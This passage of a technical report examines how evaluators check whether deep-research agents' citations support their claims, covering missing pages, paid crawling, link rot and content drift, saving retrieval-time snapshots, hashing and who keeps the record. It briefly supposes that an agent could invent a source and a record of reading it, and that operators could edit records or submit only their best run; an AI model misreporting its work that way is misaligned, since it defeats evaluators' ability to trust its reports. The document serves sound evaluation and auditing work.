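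Seo and colleagues consider their failure rates conservative because the missing pages come mostly from less reliable kinds of site. That makes sense for their measure of whether a source suits the question. It's less clear for whether a source supports the claim, since a forum post can support a claim about what its users recommend as well as a newspaper can support a claim about an election.

The loss distorts a citation-accuracy score only if the missing citations support their claims more or less often than the rest. Suppose an agent cites 50 news articles, which support its claims 80% of the time, and 50 forum posts, which support them 60% of the time. Its true accuracy is 70%. At Seo and colleagues' failure rates, the evaluator would retrieve about 40 of the articles and 16 of the posts, and measure 74%. This error is modest for one agent, but it could change the ranking of two agents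 that cite different kinds of sites.

The uncertainty is much larger without assumptions about the missing pages. Seo and colleagues retrieved the pages for 63.2% of all citations, and judged that 30.6% of the citations they could evaluate misrepresented their source. Assuming that rate applies to all the retrieved pages, the rate for all citations would be 19% (0.306 × 0.632) if every missing page was cited faithfully, and 56% if none was.

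### Paid crawling and signed identity

Sites are starting to charge AI companies for access, which may make it more common for agents and evaluators to be served different pages. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes the situation as of September 2026. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, in private beta since July 2025, lets a site admit, charge or block each AI crawler it can identify. A crawler that has to pay receives code 402, "Payment Required", and Cloudflare handles the payment. In July 2026, Cloudflare began Pay Per Use, an experiment with the search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com that pays publishers when their content appears in an answer.

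An evaluator that receives HTTP status code 402 (Payment Required) knows that the site charges crawlers for the page. But sites send this code only to crawlers they have identified, so an evaluator's unidentified program may get the ordinary page or a bot check instead, with no sign that the agent's operator paid.

Cloudflare also announced a stricter default for websites that join from 15 September 2026. On pages with advertising, it would block crawlers that collect training data and agents that fetch pages for users, unless the owner opts out. The block would not cover crawlers used only for search. An agent could therefore receive a search engine's copy of an article even if the site blocks agents from fetching it directly. Chowdhury puts Cloudflare's share of the web at more than 20%, so the default could affect many new sites.

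To charge one crawler and admit another, a site has to know who is visiting. Any program can claim to be ClaudeBot, as Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' own requests did. Web Bot Auth addresses this with digital signatures:

1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at its own web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key.
3. The site looks up the public key and checks the signature.

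A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, adopted the proposal as a standards-track document on 1 September 2026. A valid signature proves who runs the agent but doesn't determine what the agent may read or how much it should pay.

Today an evaluator can copy an agent's declared name to see what a site sends in response, but this won't work where sites check signatures, because copying the name doesn't produce a valid one. The evaluator could publish a key and ask sites for access under its own name, though a site might still treat it differently from the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that signing is voluntary, so many agents may continue to visit sites without signing their requests.

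Chowdhury goes further by proposing a file, terms.txt, that lists the price and conditions for each part of a site and each purpose. One listed purpose is research, which could suit an evaluator. An agent could present a token showing that its user has a subscription, without revealing the user's name to the site. The site would return a signed receipt recording the agent's operator, the page's path and the time. The receipt would be strong evidence that the agent received something from the cited address, but it doesn't include the page's text or a fingerprint of it, so an evaluator couldn't use it to show that its copy matches the agent's. Chowdhury has built a working prototype, but it will help evaluators only if sites and AI companies adopt it.

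### Getting closer to the agent's page

If the evaluator knows which service the agent used to fetch pages, they can fetch the cited pages through the same one. The requests then come from a similar network and specify the same format, which reduces differences caused by bot detection or by sites serving Markdown to some clients. This is practical for open-source agents that use a public service. A commercial agent's service may be closed to outsiders, or may not give them the content licensed for the product. A shared service can also hide its own mistakes. For example, if it drops the words "first half of" from a table heading, the evaluator will get the same faulty text as the agent and approve a claim that the real page doesn't support.

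Fetching pages from the agent's location is easy and removes many differences in price and language. The evaluator needs the location of the machine that fetched the page, which may be in a data centre far from the user. A server in the right country can still get a bot check that a home connection would not.

A licence, for example through a university library, gives the evaluator access to many journals and newspapers. If most of the cited sources are behind paywalls, this probably helps the check more than a better browser would. But the licence may forbid automated downloads, and the licensed database may hold a different version of an article from the one on the website.

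A person with a subscription can open most of the remaining pages, apart from private files, and sees roughly what a subscribed reader would see. Checking by hand is therefore the better test of whether the link is useful to that reader. Checking every page this way would take too long, but a sample is enough to narrow the range of possible scores. Seo and colleagues couldn't fetch the pages for 468,101 citations. Checking a random 400 of these by hand would give an estimate of the share that misrepresent their source, accurate to within about five percentage points, provided the checkers could open nearly all of the pages. Sampling each type of site separately would also show whether citations to the missing forum posts misrepresent their source more often than citations to the missing journal articles.

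If the operator's record contains the text the agent received, it can cover every cause of difference, including private files (a later section covers how to save such copies). But the operator benefits from a good result, and its licences may prevent it from sharing publishers' text. An evaluator who gets the record can compare part of it with open pages that rarely change, such as old press releases. If they match, the recorded text of the paywalled pages is more credible, though still not independently confirmed.

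## Pages that change or vanish after the agent's visit

Even if a site treats both visitors alike, the evaluator visits the page later than the agent did. Suppose the transport authority's page gave a 12% rise for the first half of 2025 when the agent read it, and the report repeated this correctly. The agent has made no mistake, but if the authority then deletes the page, the evaluator finds a dead link. If the authority instead replaces the sentence with a full-year figure, the evaluator finds a working page that doesn't support the claim.

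*Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) uses "link rot" for the loss of a page and "content drift" for a change in its text. Link rot usually produces an error message, but a reader who has never seen the old page can't detect content drift.

### How quickly pages disappear

Klein and colleagues tested more than a million links in scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012, leaving out links to other journal articles. For articles from 2012, the team's summary for the LSE (2015) gives link rot of 13% on the preprint server arXiv, 14% in PubMed Central and 22% in Elsevier journals. The summary's wording suggests that these are shares of articles, but a *Nature* article reposted in Price's *The Trouble With Reference Rot* (2015) gives the arXiv and Elsevier figures as shares of links. The team's best-known result is that one in five articles has link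 rot or drift. Among articles with at least one web link, the share rises to seven in ten. An article with more links is more likely to have at least one that has rotted or drifted, so shares of articles can't be compared with shares of links.

For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Pew Research Center used Common Crawl, a public web archive, to sample about 90,000 ordinary web pages for each year from 2013 to 2023. When Pew requested the pages again in October 2023, 38% of those from 2013 were gone, along with about 20% of those from 2021 and 8% of those from 2023. Pew counted a page as gone only if the request returned one of nine unambiguous error codes, so these figures exclude soft 404s and pages whose text had changed.

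Pages seem to disappear fastest early on. If the losses of the first two years had continued at the same rate, about two-thirds of the 2013 pages would have been gone after ten years (1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%), far more than the 38% actually lost. The comparison is rough because the samples for different years may contain different kinds of pages, but it suggests that a delay of a few months can matter more than the ten-year figure implies.

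Academic repositories, which universities run partly to keep research available, also lose pages. In *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, Macgregor and Davidson (2025) classify more than a fifth of European repositories as dead. About 12,000 scholarly works refer to content at the dead repositories' old addresses. Some of these repositories have reopened at a new address without a redirect from the old one, so a document may still be online when the link to it fails.

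A missing page can also come back. Pew followed nearly five million tweets for up to three months, and 6% of them vanished and later reappeared, for example because the account was temporarily private. An evaluator who finds a dead link should therefore try it again some days later before recording the page as gone.

### Changed text and missing facts

The most widely quoted figure for content drift comes from Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, who reused the links that Klein and colleagues had collected. They first had to establish what each page said when the article cited it:

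1. For each link, they looked in 19 web archives for the last copy from before the article's publication and the first copy from after it.
2. They compared the text of the two copies with four similarity measures, and kept the link only if all four gave the maximum score.
3. In August 2015, they compared the archived text with the live page.

Of 648,253 links with two comparable copies, 313,591 passed the second step. About a fifth of these no longer led to a live page. The researchers could compare the text for 241,091 of the rest, and the text had changed in 76% of them.

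This figure is a poor measure of how many citations had lost their support, because any change to the text counted, including a new menu item. Jones and colleagues also tried a looser rule, counting a page as stable if its average similarity score was above 80 out of 100. For articles from 2012, this raised the share of stable links from about 25% to about 60% for Elsevier and PubMed Central, and to about 70% for arXiv. About a third of the links in the original set led to a site's home page, which changes often. The most common link was to the home page of the programming language R, and an author who cites R this way probably isn't relying on any particular sentence there.

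The second step pushes the result in the other direction, since it removes pages that were already changing when the article came out. *Reference Rot Is Worse Than You Think* (2016) reports that 51.63% of the links failed this step. It describes their pages as having changed significantly, which is too strong because a small edit was enough to fail. When Jones and colleagues required the maximum score on only one of the four measures, the share that failed fell to about 36%.

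A similarity score can't show whether a page still contains a cited fact. In an example from Jones and colleagues, "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" get an average score of 91.8, high enough to count as unchanged under the looser rule. Changing "12%" to "9%" on the transport authority's page would barely affect its score, although the cited fact would be gone. A redesign with new menus could lower the score a lot while leaving the ridership sentence in place.

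Zittrain and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the links in US Supreme Court opinions by hand. By 2014, about half of the links no longer led to the intended material, according to Jones and colleagues. That measure is more relevant to a citation check, but the opinions went back to 1996, so many of the links were much older than those in a deep-research report.

### The ExpertQA re-fetch

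Zhang tested whether cited pages still supported their claims, using 6,156 claim-citation pairs from ExpertQA. Each pair came with a passage saved from the cited page in 2023, and experts had rated the support for each claim as complete or partial. Zhang fetched the pages again in October 2026 by plain download. A language model then judged each claim against the 2023 passage and then against the best-matching 4,000 characters of the current page. Zhang counted a pair as silent drift if the model found support in the 2023 passage but not in the current page.

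Of all pairs, 11.0% pointed to dead addresses, and another 36.4% failed in other visible ways, such as a refused request. The remaining 52.6% returned a success code (200). How many of these count as retrieved pages depends on whether the code alone is enough or the page must also have usable content.

| | Every success code counts | Only usable pages count |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pairs that could be checked | 52.6% | 40.5% |
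| Checked pairs whose 2023 passage supported the claim | 1,254 | 981 |
| Apparent silent drift | 274 (21.9%) | 57 (5.8%) |

Of the 274 apparent drifts, 217 (79%) came from downloads that Zhang had labelled unusable. Of these, 73 were block pages or bot checks and 48 were shells or incomplete pages, which don't show whether the real page had changed. The other 96 were error pages, substitutes or parked domains. Many of those pages have probably gone for good, so they count as link rot. A measure of content drift should leave them out, but a reader who clicks the link still won't find the source.

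The false drift can also distort comparisons between systems. Some of the ExpertQA answers used sources from Google search, and others used Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. For answers whose sources the system had retrieved before writing, apparent drift was 16.5% with Google and 33.3% with Sphere when every success code counted. With only usable pages, the figures were 5.3% and 6.2%. Most of the gap came from how easily Zhang's program could download the two sets of pages. (The corrected figures for individual systems rest on 6 to 26 cases each.)

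The 5.8% figure is uncertain. The experts had found at least partial support for every pair, but the language model accepted only about 39% of the 2023 passages for pairs whose pages returned code 200. It may have been stricter than the experts, or the short passages may have lacked context. A model that judges inconsistently will also find drift on pages that haven't changed. If, when shown equivalent text, it rejected 3% of the claims it had previously accepted, about half of the measured drift would be noise. Having the model judge a sample of the saved passages twice would show how often its verdicts change on the same text.

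Errors in the fetch labels could make the figure too high or too low. Zhang's automatic labels marked some good pages as unusable, so the count may have missed some real drift. Nobody knows how much the pages that blocked the fetch had changed.

### The effect on a score

Drift can also make a citation look correct when the page didn't support the claim at the time of the agent's visit. This can happen if the authority later publishes a full-year rise of 12%, or if a report says a planned opening has already happened and the cited page later announces it.

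A simple formula combines both errors:

measured accuracy = s(1 − d) + (1 − s)g

Here s is the share of pairs in which the page supported the claim when the agent read it, d is the share of those pairs that had lost support by the time of the check, and g is the share of originally unsupported pairs that had gained support by then. The formula applies to pairs whose pages the evaluator can still read, and holds if the judge makes no mistakes.

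If an agent has s = 0.9 and no bad citation becomes good (g = 0), the evaluator measures 0.9 × (1 − 0.058) = 84.8% with Zhang's lower figure for drift and 0.9 × (1 − 0.219) = 70.3% with the higher one. Real changes to the pages lower the agent's score by about five points, and accepting every success code lowers it by about 14 more.

Dead links can lower the score further. If the evaluator counts them as unsupported, and 11% of the links have died, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.942 = 75.5%. This assumes that pages the evaluator can't access change and disappear as often as the rest.

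The two errors cancel only when sd = (1 − s)g. For the agent with s = 0.9 and d = 0.058, g would have to be 0.52, meaning more than half of its bad citations would have to become good. That is very unlikely, so drift will nearly always lower a good agent's score. For an agent with s = 0.5, the errors cancel when g equals d.

Zhang didn't report g, and the evaluator can't reliably get it from the same data by counting the pairs in which the judge rejected the 2023 passage but accepted the current page. The passage was only an excerpt, and the rest of the page may already have supported the claim in 2023.

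If two agents cite pages that change at the same rates, drift narrows the gap between their scores but keeps their order, as long as d + g is less than 1. The order can change if they cite different kinds of pages. Suppose one agent has 90% accuracy and cites mostly live pages, of which 20% lose the cited fact, while another has 80% accuracy and cites documents of which only 2% lose it. With g = 0, the more accurate agent scores 72.0% and the other scores 78.4%.

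### Pages that change fastest

Prices and live news probably change fastest. A shop can raise a price within minutes of the agent's visit, and a newspaper may rewrite a developing story several times a day at the same address. The older studies summarised by Klein and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues support this only indirectly. Cho and Garcia-Molina found in 2000 that more than 40% of pages on .com sites changed every day, compared with less than 10% elsewhere. Later work found that popular pages changed faster than others and that educational and government pages changed less. PDFs of journal articles hardly change.

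Software documentation changes more slowly but can change a great deal in a year. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten collections of code and documentation as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025. The collection for LangChain, an AI software library, shrank by 67%. A language model still found support somewhere in the ten collections for all but one of 640 facts needed to answer programmers' questions. LangChain's share of the supporting documents fell from 50.9% to 24.8%, as other projects covered more of the same material.

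A claim about LangChain can remain well supported elsewhere after the relevant text disappears from its cited page. An evaluator who searches for the fact may find it in another project's documentation. That helps establish that the claim is true, but it doesn't show what the cited page contained when the agent read it.

Wikis change often, but most keep their old versions. If a report cites a Wikipedia article, the evaluator can usually open the version that was current when the agent ran. GitHub projects keep a similar history, which Kuissi and colleagues used to recover the 2024 documents. Frequent changes are less of a problem for these sources than for shop or newspaper sites that show only their latest text.

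For other pages, the best predictor of change is how much they have changed before. Klein and colleagues cite a study by Ntoulas and colleagues, which found that a page that changed a lot in one week was likely to change by a similar amount the next. An evaluator can fetch each page twice, a few days apart, and be more cautious about verdicts on the pages that changed.

### The delay before the check

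Zhang's check came three years after the ExpertQA answers, a much longer delay than in most checks of deep-research reports. For DeepResearch Bench, the delay may be hours if a developer scores a new agent straight away, or months or years if someone scores stored reports. Rao and colleagues published their existence test in 2026 using reports from 2025, so the delay was probably several months. Some of the addresses they classified as stale may have worked when the agent cited them.

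Only a few studies have measured changes over days or weeks. Adar and colleagues, whom Jones and colleagues cite, tracked the elements of web pages, such as headings and paragraphs. The table compares their median results with Pew's figures for tweets.

| Time elapsed | Page elements gone | Tweets gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 3% |
| 1 week | 5% | 10% |
| 5 weeks (elements) or 1 month (tweets) | 37% | 15% |

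After a year, 89% of the page elements were gone. Most of them were probably unrelated to any fact a report would cite, and the study dates from 2008. Still, based on both columns, checking within a day seems noticeably safer than checking after a month.

For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) asked Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google's Gemini the same questions about bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear over nine days in February 2026. Each day his program downloaded the cited pages, extracted the text and computed a checksum, a short code that changes if the text changes at all. The text usually stayed the same from one day to the next for the sites that each system cited most, though he gives no percentage.

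A few sites changed every day, including *Runner's World* when Perplexity cited it. Sielinski attributes this to timestamps, advertising and similar details that leave the readable content alone. But his program computed the checksum from the extracted text, so some text must have changed, even if it was only a date. A site also counted as changed if a single one of its cited pages did. The results are encouraging for a check within about a week, at least for product guides. They don't cover breaking news, and they leave out pages that the program couldn't download. (Sielinski works for a company in the business of AI visibility.)

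Even an immediate check can come too late if the agent received a search engine's old copy of the page, as many of the chatbots in Seiden and colleagues' test probably did. The copy might show a price that the shop had already changed. The relevant date is when the text was captured, which may be well before the date on the report.

A comparison between agents can be unfair if one agent's citations are checked after a longer delay than the other's. Suppose two agents each have a true accuracy of 90%, and an evaluator compares three-year-old reports from one with new reports from the other. At Zhang's rates, the older reports would score about 5 points lower if the evaluator ignores dead links, and about 15 points lower if dead links count as failures. Running both agents in the same week and fetching their sources on the same day would remove most of this difference.

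Evaluators can also measure drift in their own material by checking the same pairs on the day of the report and again three months later. With 400 pairs that passed the first check, they could estimate a d of about 6% to within roughly two percentage points. Estimating g is harder, because an agent with 90% accuracy would produce only about 44 unsupported pairs for every 400 supported ones. If g were 5%, only about two of the 44 would gain support, so evaluators would need to combine unsupported pairs from many reports or several agents.

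## Saving the page as the agent read it

To see the page exactly as the agent received it, an evaluator needs a retrieval-time snapshot, which is a copy saved while the agent is running. With a snapshot, paywalls, bot checks and later edits no longer affect the verdict. A later crawl is a poor substitute, since Seo and colleagues couldn't retrieve about four in ten of the pages they tried.

### What to save at each fetch

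The software that fetches pages for the agent is the best place to make the copy, because the pages already pass through it. For each fetch, it should:

1. Record the requested address, the time, and which agent asked for the page.
2. Record every redirect, the final address, the status code and the response headers.
3. Save the raw response before any program changes it.
4. If a browser displayed the page, save the visible text and a screenshot, along with any clicks or filters that led to that view.
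5. Save the exact text that went to the model after extraction and cutting.
6. Compute a hash of each saved file, a short code that changes if even one character of the file does.
7. Give the record a number for the model to cite in its draft, and replace the number with a link in the finished report.

The clicks and filters matter because a page's address doesn't always lead back to what the agent saw. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), which presents a tool for checking web agents' work, describes an agent that looks for the cheapest student flat in Detroit by filtering and sorting a property site's listings. A user who follows the link may see the listings without those settings.

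The screenshot is useful partly because text extraction can go wrong. When Zhang compared the text saved from an automated browser with what an ordinary desktop browser showed, the saved text lacked main content on 3 of 47 pages. A screenshot can show a person that a page was still loading, and it preserves charts whose numbers don't appear as text.

The software should also record failed fetches and label what came back, such as a bot check or an empty page shell. It should save the search results too, because a snippet may be all the agent saw of a page.

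When a model cites saved pages by record number, the evaluator doesn't have to match addresses afterwards. Record numbers also distinguish two visits to the same address, which may have returned different text. But a model can cite the wrong number, so the evaluator still has to check whether the cited record supports the claim.

### The page and the text given to the model

The raw page shows whether the source supports the claim, while the text given to the model shows whether the agent had the evidence. Suppose the transport authority publishes its 12% rise in a table headed "First half of 2025", and the extraction program drops the heading but keeps "2025" from the page title. The model then reports a 12% rise for the whole year. Checking the raw page reveals that the claim is wrong, and comparing it with the text the model received reveals that the extraction program caused the error.

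| | Model's text supports the claim | Model's text doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Raw page supports the claim | The citation is good, and the agent had the evidence | A reader can confirm the claim, but the agent got it elsewhere |
| Raw page doesn't support the claim | Extraction or summarising changed the meaning | The agent cited a page that gave it no basis for the claim |

Hirsch and colleagues measured how often errors arise between the page and the model. They first checked whether full pages supported the snippets that a system had copied from them word for word. The full page did not support 3.8% of snippets in AI-Q and 6.4% in MS-Agent, because the excerpting had removed necessary context.

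Summaries varied much more. Only 0.9% of the sampled summary sentences contained a mistake in MS-Agent, which summarises one page at a time, compared with 62.0% in AI-Q, which summarises all the results of a search together. These mistakes include missing citations as well as invented content, so the 62.0% overstates how often the meaning changed. Still, an evaluator who kept only AI-Q's summaries could not tell which were wrong.

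Hirsch and colleagues traced errors using only the agents' logs, without crawling any cited pages. This avoids drift and blocking, and it gives the judge much less to read than the full text of every source. It also lets a program check that each supporting passage the judge picks out appears word for word in the logged text. If a passage doesn't, the judge has to try again.

The method can trace an error back only to the earliest text saved. If a search service returned a faulty summary and the log has no copy of the underlying page, the error looks like evidence.

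### File formats and storage

Web archives usually store pages as WARC files, which contain the requests and responses with their headers and times. HAR files contain much the same information, though WARC can store repeated content once. Either format keeps the images, scripts and style sheets that a browser needs to rebuild the page.

Reopening a saved page doesn't always reproduce the original, because its scripts run again, perhaps in a newer browser and without the servers they first contacted. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format that also records what happened during the first visit. Each bundle contains a screenshot, a HAR file and a graph of what the page's scripts did in the browser.

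They tested it on the home pages of about 8,000 popular sites by counting how often each site used certain browser functions. The bundles matched the counts from the original visit in 93% of cases, compared with 54% for replayed HAR and WARC files. In one example, an advertisement that had loaded during the live visit appeared only as a static logo on replay.

The difference matters less than it seems for a citation check, because the experiment counted script activity, most of which doesn't affect the page's text. But a page that loads its figures by script might replay without them, so the evaluator should save the visible text during the original visit instead of relying on replay.

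Plain text is the smallest format and the easiest for a judge to read, but the text alone can't show whether the extraction program dropped a heading or scrambled a table.

The table shows the storage needed for a report that cites 113 pages, the average for Gemini's agent in Rao and colleagues' data. The first three sizes per page are averages that Hantke and colleagues measured on 8,934 home pages. The last assumes 50,000 characters per page at one byte each.

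| What the evaluator saves | Per page | 113 pages |
|---|---|---|
| HAR file recorded between the browser and the web | 13.6 MB | 1.54 GB |
| Web Execution Bundle | 10.2 MB | 1.15 GB |
| Screenshot only | 0.4 MB | 45 MB |
| Plain text | 0.05 MB | 5.7 MB |

(The HAR file is larger than the bundle because it includes the browser's own background traffic, such as update checks.)

Home pages often have many images and ads, so these sizes may be too high for articles. But agents also open pages they don't cite. Zhang and colleagues labelled 96 recorded runs of web agents by hand and found that only 42% of the visited pages contained evidence for the answer. If the same share held for deep research, 113 cited pages would mean about 266 visited pages and 2.7 GB of bundles.

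That isn't a problem for someone checking a few reports, but an operator that produced a million would need about 1,150 terabytes to store bundles of the cited pages alone, compared with less than 6 terabytes for plain text. A sensible compromise is to keep the raw response, the model's text and a screenshot, and leave out the fonts, advertising and most images.

### Copies made at evaluation

An evaluator can also save the cited pages when downloading them for the check. This evaluation-time cache gives the judge the same text each time, so the evaluator can compare two judges fairly or rerun one with new instructions. However, the saved text may differ from what the agent read. If the transport authority changed its page in March, after the agent read it, and the evaluator saved it in April, the judge will reject the claim on every run. A reader could mistake this consistency for accuracy.

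*LongSearchEval* uses both the agent's record and later downloads of the cited pages. Liu and colleagues saved the search results, page text and failed requests from 1,600 runs in their original order. Without web access, their judges use this record to find passages related to wrong answers. But the step that decides whether an answer is right fetches the cited pages again.

That choice leaves some answers undecided. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verifier could not open any of the cited pages for 11.0% of the answer groups. The model's score is 38.5 if these groups count as failures and 50.2 if they count as correct. Saved page text could settle many of these cases, provided the agent opened the pages it cited.

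Saved pages also let other people correct a faulty check. While testing their format, Hantke and colleagues found bugs in the program behind a 2021 web-security study by Steffens and colleagues. On the new set of pages, the original program flagged 6,188 sites and the corrected one flagged 1,644. Nobody could tell how far off the published results were, because the study had not released the data needed for an accurate rerun. An evaluator who discovers that a judge was too lenient will have the same problem if the pages were not saved.

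### What a hash can show

If someone recomputes a file's hash and it matches the original, the file has almost certainly not changed since the first hash was computed. The check can't detect earlier changes. An operator could change 9% to 12% in a saved page, compute the hash afterwards, and pass every later check.

*Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* (Brandes, 2026) describes a system that records changes to clinical-trial registrations. Each record contains the source's address and a hash of the version used, and anyone can confirm that a published record is intact. But Brandes notes that regenerating identical records shows only that the system is consistent with itself, not that its copy matches the registry.

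A hash also can't replace the text it came from. Brandes's system made 109 classifications, such as whether a trial had removed an outcome after its main completion date. Readers can check 80 of them from the published package. The other 29 depend on earlier versions of the registration, which the package identifies by hash but doesn't include. Readers can't recover those versions from the hashes, but they can use the hashes to confirm that a copy found elsewhere is the right one.

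Hashing both the raw response and the extracted text of a web page helps people check whether they have the same article. A new advertisement changes the raw hash but may not change the text hash, so the text hashes can match even when two downloads differ slightly. A mismatch between text hashes proves little, since a changed date is enough to cause it.

Hashes of individual files don't reveal whether other files are missing. An operator could delete the page that gave 9% and hand over intact records of the rest. One defence is to include each record's hash in the next record, so that removing a record from the middle breaks the chain. But this doesn't prevent an operator from running the agent five times and submitting only the best run.

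*CLAIMRECEIPT* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) addresses selective reporting in a simulated market where AI agents buy and sell. Before the experiment, Zhu and Chang signed a list of the 30 transactions that should take place. When they later withheld one final record, the checking program reported that it couldn't confirm the set was complete. A deep-research agent chooses its pages as it goes, so nobody can list them in advance. But an evaluator can register the questions and the number of runs beforehand, and have the recorder number each fetch when it starts.

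This protection takes little extra time or storage. Zhu and Chang's records added 0.021% to the time the models took and used 9.9 KB per transaction, although the records didn't contain whole web pages.

### Who keeps the record

The value of a record depends on who could have altered it. The agent is the weakest choice for keeping the record, because a model that invents a source can also invent a record of having read it.

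A separate recording layer is better. *K-Dense BYOK* is a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, describe how the application watches the agent's actions, hashes the files it touches, and writes the log itself. The agent has no tool for writing to the log. It can run commands, however, and the log is stored in the project's folder, so an evaluator should check whether a command could change it. (The paper comes from the company that makes the software.)

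A separate layer protects the record from the agent but not from whoever runs the computer, who for a commercial agent is the operator. Giving each program its own signing key doesn't solve this if one organisation holds all the keys, a limitation Zhu and Chang acknowledge in their own prototype.

| Who keeps the record | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own account of what it read | The account may be invented |
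| A separate recording layer | A record the agent didn't write | The computer's owner can alter it |
| The operator | Full access, including licensed text | The operator may edit or omit records |
| An outside witness | Evidence the operator can't change alone | The witness may see only part of the run, or collude |

The evaluator can keep an independent record of what the agent read by routing the agent's web traffic through a recorder on the evaluator's own machine. This works for open-source agents. Hantke and colleagues placed two such recorders between their browser and the web so that all their formats captured the same responses. Because the recorder has to decrypt the traffic, it must also check each site's security certificate, or a fake site could pass for the real one.

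A trusted timestamp requires less access. The operator sends a file's hash to an outside service, which returns signed proof that the hash existed at that time. Zhu and Chang used OpenTimestamps, which anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, to show that their list of transactions existed before the experiment. A forged page can also get a valid timestamp, but if every page is timestamped within a minute of being fetched, the operator can't rewrite a page after seeing which citations failed.

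Neither method proves to an outsider that the website sent the text, and neither does an ordinary secure connection. The agent's software checks that it has reached the right site, but the software and the site then encrypt their messages with shared keys, so the agent's operator could have made the same recording without the site.

Attested web sessions close this gap by adding a third party to the connection. In TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, this third party, called the notary, holds part of the key, so the agent's side can't forge the site's response alone. The notary then signs a statement that lets others verify what the site sent. The method requires extra computation, must run during the fetch, and fails if the notary colludes with the operator. It also can't show that other visitors got the same page or that the text reached the model.

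Most evaluators don't need this much proof. A developer looking for bugs can rely on a separate recorder and hashes. Outside witnesses make more sense for a public ranking, where operators have a commercial reason to improve their scores.

### Copyright, privacy and paywalled text

Keeping a private copy of a page to check citations is legally different from publishing it, and the rules vary by country. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, and keep the copies securely to verify their results, but it doesn't permit them to post the copies online. A separate exception in the directive covers commercial evaluators, but publishers can opt out of it. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether copying is fair use. The terms of a paid subscription may add restrictions.

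A cautious evaluator can keep the full copies private and publish each page's address, time and hash, along with the short passage that decided the verdict. A short quotation is usually easier to defend publishing than the whole article. But readers then have to trust the evaluator to choose the passage fairly. In the bus example, quoting "ridership rose 12%" without the table heading would hide the error.

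Encryption allows a stricter check without making the text public. Zhu and Chang encrypted their private evidence so only an auditor with the key could open it. When they withheld this evidence, the program could still confirm that no records were missing, but it returned "inconclusive" for the results. With paywalled articles, the public could check that the set of records was complete, while an auditor checked whether the articles supported the claims.

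Publishing a hash can reveal private information. If the saved text is just a percentage, anyone can hash every value from 0% to 100% and see which one matches. Zhu and Chang prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the calculation. A whole article is much harder to guess, but someone who already has a copy of a confidential file could use a plain hash to confirm that the agent read it.

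The capture may also include request headers with login cookies that let whoever holds the file act as the user. The evaluator should remove these cookies before sharing the file. Removing them changes the file, so the shared version needs a new hash. Saved forum posts and company files can contain personal details, and the people concerned may have a right to have them deleted. The evaluator can keep the verdict after deleting the text, but nobody will be able to check it again.

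### Showing the evidence to a human checker

A folder of 113 saved pages isn't much help to someone checking one sentence. HANSEL addresses a similar problem for agents that search and filter websites. A language model reads the agent's log and final answer, then picks out the pages and passages the answer relied on. The tool opens those pages, repeats the agent's clicks and filters, and highlights the passages in red.

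On the 96 labelled runs, 80.2% of the pages the model picked were relevant, and it found 86.3% of the pages it should have. Reviewers judged 83.8% of the highlighted passages to be valid. Some of the rejected passages weren't on the page, because the model had mistaken reasoning in the log for page text.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 14 people to check eight answers each, four of which were wrong. Each person used HANSEL for half of the answers and an ordinary interface with source links for the other half. Both interfaces showed the agent's steps.

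| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time when the final answer was correct | 168 s | 130 s |
| Correct final answers, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Mean confidence (out of 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving is fairly convincing, but the difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is more worrying because people using HANSEL still ended up with a wrong answer in about a third of the cases where the agent had made a mistake, and some had only checked that the agent took the expected steps.

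HANSEL also opens live pages, which suits its purpose because users can correct a wrong filter and continue the search. In a citation check, however, the live page may have changed since the agent read it. An evaluator could use HANSEL's highlighting on the saved copy and put a link to the live page beside it.

HANSEL tells its model to choose highlights that follow the path to the agent's answer and to leave out abandoned plans. The checker might therefore never see a page that the agent read but ignored because it gave a different figure. A tool for checking citations should also search the saved pages for passages that contradict the claim and highlight them in a different colour.

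## Public web archives and fixed document collections

If nobody saved a page while the agent was running, the evaluator may still find a copy in a public web archive, made by an organisation with no stake in the agent's score. An evaluator who runs the agent can avoid this problem by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of documents that both the agent and the judge read.

### Putting a copy in an archive

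The Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, has captured more than a trillion web pages, according to the Archive's *Keep the News in the Wayback Machine* (2026). Most captures come from routine crawls, so their dates are unrelated to when an agent visited the page. The Wayback Machine's Save Page Now feature lets any person or program submit an address for immediate capture. The saved copy gets its own address, which contains the date and time of the capture.

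Perma.cc archives web pages for individual citations. Harvard's law school library built it because links in legal writing kept breaking. An author submits an address, and the service saves the page and returns a short link for the footnote. If the capture fails, the author can upload a file instead. An uploaded file's reliability depends on the person who uploaded it, so an evaluator should check how the copy was made.

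With Robust Links, which Macgregor and Davidson describe as a remedy for decaying references, an author archives a page when citing it and includes the original address, the address of the copy and the date in the link. A reader can open either version, and a program can read all three details directly from the link.

A deep-research agent's software could submit the address of every page it fetches to a public archive. The archive would visit the page itself a few seconds later, so it might save a bot check instead of the article the agent received. The software should also skip private addresses. Some shared files open for anyone who has the link, and submitting one could publish its contents.

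### Finding the copies nearest the visit

Usually nobody has requested a capture, and the evaluator has to look for one that already exists. The Memento protocol makes this possible by date across many archives:

1. The evaluator's program sends the page's address and the date of the agent's visit to a service called a TimeGate.
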